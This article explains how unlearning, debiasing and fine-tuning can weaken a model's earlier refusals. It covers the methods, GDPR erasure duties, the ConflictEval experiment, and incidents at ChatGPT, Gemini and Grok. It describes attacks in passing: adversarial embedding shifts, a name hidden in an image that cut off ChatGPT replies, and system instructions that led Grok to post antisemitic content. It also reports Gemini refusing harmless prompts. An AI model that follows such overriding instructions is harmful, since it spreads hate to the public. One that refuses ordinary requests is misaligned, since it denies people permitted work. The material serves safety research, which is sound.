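# How Privacy Unlearning and Fairness Updates Can Weaken a Model's Earlier Safeguards

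## How models are changed after safety training

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict tokens in an enormous body of text. In safety tuning, they then train it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

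Developers continue to change models after release, for example to comply with a request to delete personal data or a revised company policy on stereotyped answers. Each change has a narrow purpose, but even if it succeeds, it can weaken the model's existing safeguards. These may include refusing certain requests, not revealing data that an earlier change removed, and showing less bias than before. Developers will not notice the damage if they test only whether the change achieved its purpose.

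### The life of a model

Suppose a company pretrains a model on web pages, including an old forum post that contains a man's home address. The company then safety-tunes the model so that it declines to write malware or help with fraud, and releases it. Some months later, the man discovers that the model can recite his address. He asks the company to delete the address under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a European Union privacy law that lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in several circumstances, such as when it was processed unlawfully. Later, the company revises its fairness policy because the model tends to assume that nurses are women.

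Researchers have considered what happens when a model is changed to delete data after safety training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for removing data from language models, describes deletion as a public service in which users file requests and the developer processes them, then publishes an updated model. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a deletion request that reaches a model already tuned for safety.

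The most thorough way to remove the man's address would be to delete the forum post from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this generally infeasible because the training data is so large. The company would also have to repeat the safety tuning and test the new model. It therefore makes a post-hoc edit, which changes the trained model without fully retraining it. It does the same when its fairness policy changes, for the same reasons.

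Engineers can change the model's weights, or they can leave the weights alone and control its input or output. A system instruction is text that the developer places before every conversation, such as an order never to discuss the man's address. An output filter is separate software that reads the model's answer and blocks it if the address appears. Both are cheap and quick to install, but the address remains in the weights. Qiu and colleagues warn that such simple guardrails may fail against malicious attacks. Anyone who obtains the weights can also run the model without the instruction or filter.

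These options can affect earlier safeguards to different degrees. An output filter leaves the model and its refusals unchanged. A system instruction can affect more, because the model processes it with every request, including harmful ones. A change to the weights can affect the most, and it is the only option that might remove the address rather than suppress it. Ren and colleagues build their survey on this distinction, and suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression could be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

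### Safety tuning with DPO and CAT

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to do the safety tuning. The developer collects prompts with two answers each, a preferred one that is safe and a rejected one that is not, and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the frozen copy. The quantity

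$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. DPO adjusts the weights so that $r_\theta$ is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. The objective is relative. It does not require the model to lose the ability to write the harmful answer, which only has to become less likely than the refusal.

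Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT) prepares a model for attempts to get around its refusals. A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In CAT, an algorithm starts from a harmful prompt and looks for small shifts in the embeddings that push the model towards a harmful answer. The developer then updates the weights so that the model answers safely despite the shifts, and training alternates between these two steps. The shifted embeddings need not correspond to any words a user could type, but the idea is that a model that withstands them will also withstand cleverly worded prompts.

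### Deleting data exactly or approximately

Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The data to be unlearned, here the forum post, is called the forget set. The retain set is the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same. In principle this is the rest of the training data, but in practice it is a sample.

Exact unlearning means retraining on the retain set alone. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes with a scheme called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint after every slice. The system then combines the models' predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard with the record and retrains its model from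 the last checkpoint saved before the record was added. The other models never saw the record, so they don't need retraining.

SISA is attractive because it guarantees that the retrained model has not seen the deleted record. However, it requires storing many checkpoints, and the developer must adopt it before training begins, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Qiu and colleagues add that the versions for language models mostly cover training after pretraining, and that some save only small added components instead of whole models. The man's address was in the pretraining data, so SISA would come too late to remove it.

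Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model. Ideally, the resulting model's outputs would match those of a model retrained without the deleted data, but nobody can compute that target without retraining. Researchers instead train the model to lower a substitute measure, called a loss, hoping that a low loss means the data's influence is gone.

The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data, and gradient ascent reverses the sign. For the forget set $D_f$, the developer minimizes

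$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing the address, and each further step damages the weights. Developers therefore usually add a second term and minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$, where $\lambda$ sets the second term's strength. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how much the model's predictions on that set differ from the original model's.

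Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) slows the collapse by borrowing half of DPO. It treats the forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. The NPO gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta r_\theta)$. At the start, the model and its frozen copy agree, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, once the model has cut an answer's probability to a tenth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.18, and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls further. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

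Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) ignores the output and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes in each of its layers. The developer picks a layer $\ell$ and a fixed random direction $u$. Training then pushes the activations $h_\ell$ on forget-set text towards that direction, while holding the activations on retain-set text close to those of the frozen original:

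$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|h_\ell(x;\theta) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\|^2.$$

The constant $c$ sets the length of the random target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. According to Qiu and colleagues, only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it need updating. When a prompt then involves the forgotten topic, the layers after $\ell$ receive something close to noise. Although RMU changes the weights, Ren and colleagues class it as suppression because it disrupts access to the knowledge and may leave the knowledge in place. They class gradient ascent and NPO as removal because that is what these methods are intended to do, but they also review evidence that many such methods may only suppress knowledge in practice.

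### Editing for fairness

Debiasing is an edit meant to reduce stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups. One approach reuses the deletion methods, with stereotypes as the forget set. Dianqing Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, apply NPO to stereotyped sentences while training the model to keep their anti-stereotyped counterparts. Both parts of the loss favor the anti-stereotyped sentences, so training can overshoot and leave the model with the opposite prejudice. When tests on held-out data show overshoot for a type of bias, they swap its forget and retain sets. *MASCRDM* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, gives the trigger for the swap as a score below 50 on StereoSet, a test on which 50 means the model prefers neither stereotyped nor anti-stereotyped sentences.

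Task-vector editing, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, works by arithmetic on the weights. The developer first makes the model worse on purpose, by training a copy on biased text. Subtracting the original weights $\theta$ from the weights of the biased copy, number by number, gives the task vector $\tau$. The developer then moves the original model the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\tau.$$

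The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to such settings as the method's main weakness. Prejudice is only part of what changed while the copy trained on biased text, and $\tau$ includes all of those changes. If the training also made the copy readier to write abuse, subtracting $\tau$ could even strengthen refusals in the original. If it made the copy more cautious in some respect, the subtraction would make the original less cautious in that respect.

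### Why a narrow edit reaches other behavior

A language model does not store its refusals in one file and the man's address in another. The same weights take part in both, so an update that alters one can alter the other. A short calculation makes this more precise. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ be the loss for the deletion and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ a loss that is high when the model complies with harmful requests. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the deletion loss changes the safety loss by approximately

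$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}.$$

The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and every deletion step makes the model less safe, whereas deletion improves safety if they point the same way. The formula doesn't determine the sign, which may well differ between models or methods.

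If an update increases $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, training does not correct it, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is not part of the training objective. The retain term helps preserve only the behavior that the retain set samples. If that set consists of encyclopedia questions, a model can answer all of them as before while complying with more requests for malware, and the training loss will not increase.

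Barez and colleagues report that gradient ascent over all the weights tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge along with the target. They also point out that deletion requests arrive one after another, so each edit starts from a model that the previous edit has already degraded, and the losses can accumulate. Side effects are sometimes beneficial. *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024) reports that unlearning gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also lowered bias about race and religion. Like the harmful effects, this one fell outside the edit's stated target, which shows that the target is a poor guide to what an edit will change.

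### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The first clear warning came from changes that had nothing to do with privacy or fairness. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, usually to adapt it to a job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that it could weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples were harmless. Their title gives the result: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

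In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds for the kinds of fine-tuning that most people use, which need little compute. These methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of new parameters. LoRA adds small matrices to the frozen ones, and IA3 adds vectors that scale some of the model's internal computations. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train a string of artificial embeddings placed before the user's text. The team chose methods and models by their popularity on Hugging Face, a public model repository, where LoRA accounted for about 48,000 of some 50,000 usable entries. They used all four methods to fine-tune seven- to eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on two cleaned collections of ordinary chat data.

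The experiment used six training settings with three repeats of each and produced 264 models. The team dropped 10 that failed to run and 19 whose conversation had deteriorated badly, leaving 235. To measure safety, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and classified the answers as safe or unsafe using another model, LLaMA-Guard 2. The safety score is the percentage of answers classified as safe. Before fine-tuning, it was 93.9 for Llama, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen and 55.2 for Mistral.

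Across all 235 models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. IA3 raised safety, while both prompt-based methods lowered it, P-Tuning in all 11 categories. Taraghi and colleagues call the gains of LoRA and IA3 significant, but their test for LoRA gives p = 0.0587, just above their threshold of 0.05. Among the base models, only Gemma declined significantly, and its score fell in every category. The largest average drops were in fraud, adult content and child abuse content, and the last two had been among the original models' safest categories.

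The team also varied the size of the added components in one part of the experiment, with these average changes in the safety score:

| Method | Smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning (20, 50, 100 embeddings) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning (20, 50, 100 embeddings) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that such settings change the size of the effects but not the general pattern. That seems too strong for P-Tuning, where the worst result in the table becomes a small gain when the string of embeddings is longer. The main experiment used the shortest string, so it probably overstates how dangerous P-Tuning is in general.

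Fairness got worse more consistently than safety did. The fairness test had 15,876 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In half of them, the text does not contain the answer and the model should say so. Accuracy on these ambiguous questions fell significantly overall, and in the worst-affected quarter of cases it fell by 13 percentage points or more. IA3 was the only method with no significant loss on any fairness measure. Another 96 models, fine-tuned on programming exercises, also became less safe on average, so the loss of safety is not limited to models fine-tuned on chat data.

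Some of these results call for caution. According to its documentation, Mistral has no moderation mechanism, so a drop in its score can hardly be a loss of safety tuning. For Llama with Prompt-Tuning, the apparent robustness rests on at most three of the original 18 models, because 13 were removed for poor conversation (of the 19 removed across all models) and two had failed to run. The reliance on an automatic judge is a smaller concern. When the team had GPT-4.1, a larger general-purpose model, redo 19,800 of the judgments, the two judges agreed on 86 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the method, and ranked the methods in the same order.

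The prompt-based results also complicate the explanation from shared weights, because Prompt-Tuning made models less safe without altering any of the original weights. In that case, the harmless task and the harmful request shared the added input, which precedes both. A developer who leaves the weights alone and instead changes what the model reads before each request has therefore not ruled out side effects, although a written system instruction is a much milder intervention than a trained string of embeddings.

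Fine-tuning on chat data or programming exercises can weaken a model's refusals, even though the data contains nothing aimed at a safeguard. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning and debiasing, which train directly against something the model has learned, can also weaken refusals. The extra training alone may not fully explain this. In four cases where a protective edit had raised some other risk, the researchers gave models a matching amount of harmless fine-tuning, and this did not reproduce the increase.

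## How companies have handled deletion requests and fairness complaints

### The duty to delete

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the duty to delete on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. The United Kingdom kept the article's wording when it left the European Union. Its version, in *Rights of the data subject*, requires the controller to erase the data "without undue delay" once one of several grounds applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains the grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Two of them fit the man whose home address came from an old forum post. Either the company had no lawful basis for using the post, or he objects to its use and the company has no legitimate grounds that override his objection. Another article gives the company one month to tell him what it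 has done, or three if the request is complex, and a company is unlikely to retrain a large model in that time to remove one address.

Deleting the post from the stored training data is easy. Whether the duty extends to the weights depends on whether they contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about this. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. On that view, the man has rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. Two months later, the Irish regulator said that Europe's national authorities had no common position and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, to provide one.

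The EDPB answered that December, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To accept that it is, a regulator needs evidence that nobody can extract personal data about the people in the training data, and that the model's answers do not relate to those people. In both cases, the regulator considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators judge each model separately, but some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as a voice model fine-tuned to mimic one person.

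An output filter helps with only part of this test. It may make a user unlikely to get the man's address by asking for it, but it doesn't stop someone who holds the weights from extracting it. The filter is therefore poor evidence for a company that publishes its weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers has a better argument, because outsiders can reach the model only through the filter, but the EDPB also considers the means available to the company itself.

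The EDPB's opinion gives developers a legal reason to try to remove personal data from a model. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully and the data is still in the model, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects later use. If the company then makes the model anonymous and can demonstrate that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

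### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment deals directly with removing data from models, but only for special categories of personal data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and the amendment would add one for developing and operating AI.

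The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) reproduces the exception's conditions. The developer must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds some in its datasets or in the model, it must remove it, unless removal requires disproportionate effort. The Commission's main example of such effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is removing memorized data when this would mean re-engineering the model. In that case, the developer must instead protect the data from being disclosed or used to infer outputs.

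This fallback would give suppression a legal basis for sensitive data. A simple filter might still not satisfy the rule, because a model can use what it has learned about someone's health in an answer without mentioning it. The rule also would not help the man with the forum post, since a home address is not in a special category.

Member states have since revised the text. Under a draft that Cyprus prepared while chairing the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception would not cover data collected through prompts. The draft kept the fallback for cases where erasure is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It also said that it had added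 safeguards to the exception for sensitive data, as The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

Another clause, now numbered Article 88 bis, could matter more to ordinary deletion requests. It concerns legitimate interest, a lawful basis for processing personal data without consent. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would automatically make almost any processing of personal data for AI lawful. The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), which examines the draft of 2 October, reads it more narrowly. On this reading, a company would still have to define its interest, show that the processing is necessary and weigh that interest against the person's rights, but lawmakers would have settled part of the assessment in advance.

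The narrower reading seems better supported, since the clause keeps the existing three-part test. Even so, the man would find it harder to argue that the company had no lawful basis and would have to rely more on his right to object. The member states' text keeps that right, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. noyb replies that the right would apply anyway, so restating it adds no protection.

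None of this is law yet, so Article 17 still applies as it stands. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and talks between the two institutions cannot begin until it does. The talks had not begun by 24 November 2026, the date of *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. According to the bulletin, the member states also want to simplify how organizations handle unfounded or excessive requests from individuals.

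### How OpenAI handles removal requests

OpenAI said in an April 2023 post, *Our approach to AI safety*, that it removes personal information from its training data where feasible, fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private individuals' information, and responds to deletion requests. The fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it refuses such requests, but does not remove any personal information stored in them, so a later edit can weaken this safeguard.

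OpenAI published the post a few days after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. When the Garante lifted the order at the end of April, it reported that OpenAI had introduced a way for people to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI had told the Garante that correcting the inaccuracies was technically impossible for the time being. In its privacy policy, the company has since warned that it may be unable to correct every error and has offered instead to remove a person's information from ChatGPT's output. OpenAI could do this without changing the model's weights.

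Blocking can suppress more than the disputed information. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint over ChatGPT repeatedly giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, who had asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block data when a prompt contained the person's name, but only by blocking everything about that person.

### The names ChatGPT would not output

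In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and would stop mid-reply with an error message. They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. A third was Guido Scorza, a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

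OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write the name again. The company confirmed to TechCrunch that the tool was meant to protect privacy, but would not explain how it worked or how names got onto its list. It is therefore unclear whether any particular name was blocked because of a deletion request. Some users suspected that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had asked for the block, which he denied.

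The replies broke off partway, which suggests that a separate program was checking the text as the model produced it. A model trained to refuse would normally write a refusal, but this one had started to answer before it was cut off. The block on "David Mayer" was also quick to reverse, as one would expect if the name were on a list of blocked terms. Undoing a change to the weights would have meant restoring or retraining a model.

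Suppose OpenAI had blocked the name of the man with the forum post. His address would still be in the weights, and a user might get it by asking where the person who wrote the post lives, without the name appearing. Blocking the address too would stop that answer, but not one that spells the address backwards or translates the street name. Someone with direct access to the model could also look for traces of the post using membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. An output filter would not prevent this.

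Blocking also caused new failures. It applied to everyone called David Mayer, including a theatre historian who had died the year before. It gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for his experiments with prompts, hid the name in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT's reply broke off when it read the image. A website owner could have used the same method to stop ChatGPT from summarizing a page. Although blocking was meant to protect privacy, anyone who found a blocked name learned that OpenAI had some reason to treat it as sensitive.

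It is harder to say whether blocking a name counts as erasure. A Belgian case about paper records, summarized by Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, offers a partial comparison. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his entry but left it readable, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered actual erasure. In October 2026, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice said in a non-binding opinion that the GDPR covers such registers and that, if the man is entitled to erasure, the diocese must obscure whatever identifies him but may keep other details. A blocked name resembles the crossed-out entry because the information is still there, but anyone who opened the register could read the entry, while ChatGPT's users cannot inspect its weights.

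Because OpenAI's block was an output filter, it did not change the model's refusals. The company accepted a crude privacy measure whose side effects were obvious but easy to undo.

### Google's tuning of Gemini for diversity

Image generators have often drawn doctors as white men and nurses as women. In July 2022, OpenAI addressed this in its generator DALL·E 2 with a technique that it said worked at the system level, outside the image model. The technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images showed people of diverse backgrounds with the technique in place.

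Google had a similar goal for its chatbot Gemini, which gained the ability to draw people in February 2024. Users soon posted historically inaccurate pictures it had made, including some of Black and Asian people in the uniforms of German soldiers from 1943. They also reported that Gemini refused to draw white couples but drew couples of other ethnicities. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people within three weeks of the launch.

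Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in a blog post on 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature used an image model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. Raghavan wrote that the tuning for variety did not account for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. He said these two problems caused the failure.

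A rule like the one OpenAI described for DALL·E 2 could cause the first error. If the rule checks only whether a prompt specifies a race, it treats a request for a German soldier in 1943 the same as a request for a firefighter. It is uncertain whether Gemini worked this way. Raghavan wrote of "tuning" without saying whether Google had changed weights, instructions or both. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to *The Washington Post* that Google might have been adding terms for ethnic diversity to users' prompts behind the scenes. That would explain the pictures without any change to the weights, but Google did not confirm it.

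Historical accuracy suffered, and so did fairness in the case of the couples, since Gemini treated the same request differently depending on the group. The refusal of harmful requests did not fail. Google reported no increase in violent or explicit pictures, and Gemini began refusing too often. The incident is therefore weak evidence that fairness edits make a model less safe. It does show that a fairness measure can fail to achieve fairness when its developer has not tested the cases where it should have no effect.

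The repair took about six months. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the responses were unacceptable and promised better launch procedures, evaluations and adversarial testing. At the end of August 2024, Google began restoring the feature with a newer image model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. It kept some restrictions, including a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Because Google changed the model and the surrounding product together, outsiders cannot tell which change solved the problem.

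### xAI's change to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk had complained that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, repeated the views of mainstream media, and xAI wanted it to defer to them less. The change concerned political neutrality. It was not debiasing, because nobody was trying to reduce stereotypes or unequal treatment of groups. The case is still relevant because xAI altered how Grok handled contested subjects, and the model's protection against hate speech failed.

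xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies to users who mention it. On 8 July 2025, the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained on 12 July that an update to the software that prepares Grok's input had unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt late on 7 July. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which means the weights had not changed.

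The company tested removing different instructions to find the lines responsible, and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

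This explanation may be incomplete. xAI had published some of Grok's instructions, and on 6 July it added one telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that instruction on 8 July, as the posts spread, but did not list it among the three causes. The instruction may have played no part, but xAI added it deliberately, whereas it attributed the failure to an accident. Outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiments on the full system.

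In either version, a few sentences of ordinary written instructions were enough to override the earlier safeguard, which was the model's tendency to refuse to produce hate speech. Prompt-Tuning used a trained string of embeddings to weaken refusals. The written instructions came from the developer, whose instructions models learn to follow, which gave them an advantage over a request for malware.

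An organizational safeguard also failed. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process. It promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and announced a 24-hour monitoring team. Less than two months later, a software update added the old instructions to the prompt, and xAI said it did not notice the posts until the following afternoon.

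xAI suspended the account's replies, removed the old instructions, restructured the software and tested the whole system before switching it back on. The effects lasted a little longer than the instructions did. Grok 4, a new version that xAI released that week, sometimes gave its surname as Hitler. The company explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the jokes about "MechaHitler". xAI dealt with this, too, by changing the instructions.

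### Deleting data from the weights of a released model

The three companies' accounts of these incidents describe name blocking, tuning for variety and a faulty prompt:

| Case | What changed | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2024 | Apparently an output filter | Ordinary replies that contained a blocked name | OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" |
| Gemini, February 2024 | "Tuning" that Google did not specify further | Historical accuracy and equal treatment of requests | Google suspended pictures of people and later introduced a new image model |
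| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions | Refusal to produce hate speech | xAI removed the instructions and restructured the software |

None of the accounts describes removing personal data from a model's weights, so these incidents cannot show whether privacy unlearning weakens refusals in a commercial product. Companies may have made such edits without reporting them, since developers seldom publish everything they change between versions and would not have to announce that a routine update included unlearning. If refusals then became weaker, users would have no way to trace the change to the unlearning.

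Researchers have published models with unlearned weights, although for purposes other than privacy. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They reported needing about one GPU hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original pretraining, and they put the edited model online for others to test. They tested whether the model could still recall the books, and found that its scores on standard tests of reasoning and common sense barely changed. Those standard tests do not measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so a loss of safety could have gone unnoticed.

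## Unlearning and debiasing a safety-tuned model: the ConflictEval experiment

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues systematically test whether later edits weaken a model's earlier safeguards. Using the ConflictEval framework, they apply one protective edit to a model, then another aimed at a different risk, and score both risks along the way. They call the result a defense conflict if the later edit reduces its target risk but weakens the earlier protection.

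The problem also occurs outside language models. A research summary from Aalto University (2026) lists conflicts among defenses as one of several unintended interactions in machine learning. ConflictEval always tests two edits in sequence, whereas CrossRiskEval, the framework in *From Defender to Devil?* (2025), measures how a defense against one risk changes other risks.

### Six models and six edits

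The team used two models from each of three families: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All six are chat versions from 2024, and their makers had already given them some safety training.

The experiment used two edits for each risk. DPO and CAT train a model to refuse harmful requests, NPO and RMU unlearn data, and task-vector editing and Unbias, an unlearning method by Dianqing Liu and colleagues, reduce bias. Each of the six edits can come before any of the four that target a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

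The edits used their usual settings, and the second included nothing to preserve the effects of the first. ConflictEval therefore shows what happens when a developer applies a published method without considering earlier safeguards. A developer who added harmful requests and refusals to the retain set might get better results.

### Invented authors, harmful requests and stereotypes

To test a deletion, researchers need to know what a model has learned about a person and where it learned it. For a real person this is nearly impossible, because the facts could be anywhere in the pretraining data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, solved this problem by using fictitious authors, whom no model could have learned about in pretraining. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 such authors, based on details such as a birthplace, a birth year, a genre and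 the parents' professions. Researchers fine-tune a model on the 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the rest.

This is fairly close to the case of the man with the forum post. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, because they expect most deletion requests to concern documents that are rare in the training data. However, a model learns the man's address during pretraining, whereas it learns about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Removing recently learned facts may disturb the model's other behavior more, or less, than removing old ones, and ConflictEval cannot show which.

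Meng and colleagues fine-tuned all six models on the TOFU data and took the results as their starting point. They measure privacy risk by extraction strength. Take a question whose answer has $T$ tokens, and give the model the question plus the first $k$ tokens of the answer. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which the model completes the rest word for word. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) then defines extraction strength as

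$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}.$$

A score of 1 means the model recites the entire answer from the question alone. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to recite the rest, the score is 0.75. ConflictEval averages this score over the questions in the forget set.

ConflictEval follows the evaluation code of *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which notes that a model can score well on word overlap by matching parts of an answer that have nothing to do with the fact in question. Exact matching avoids this problem, but it can miss knowledge the model still has. *OpenUnlearning* cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the prompts raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. A low extraction strength therefore shows that the model no longer recites the answer to the original question, but doesn't show that the data is gone.

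To measure safety, Meng and colleagues used 404 harmful prompts about malicious use and toxic content from the benchmark *SALAD-Bench* (2024). They left out the unfair representation category, so the safety and fairness scores overlap little. Each model answered every prompt three times, with some randomness in the wording, so each attack success rate is based on 1,212 answers. Another model, MD-Judge version 0.2, rated the answers, and the team counted those above a fixed threshold as harmful. In *SALAD-Bench*, the original MD-Judge performed about as well as GPT-4 on two outside datasets and clearly better than LlamaGuard, another automatic judge.

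The ConflictEval experiment used only prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one of the six starting models. This raises the scores because it removes every request that all six models refused. A starting rate of 0.57 therefore does not mean that a model complies with 57 percent of harmful requests in general. Fine-tuning on TOFU may also have slightly weakened refusals before the experiment began, as harmless fine-tuning sometimes does.

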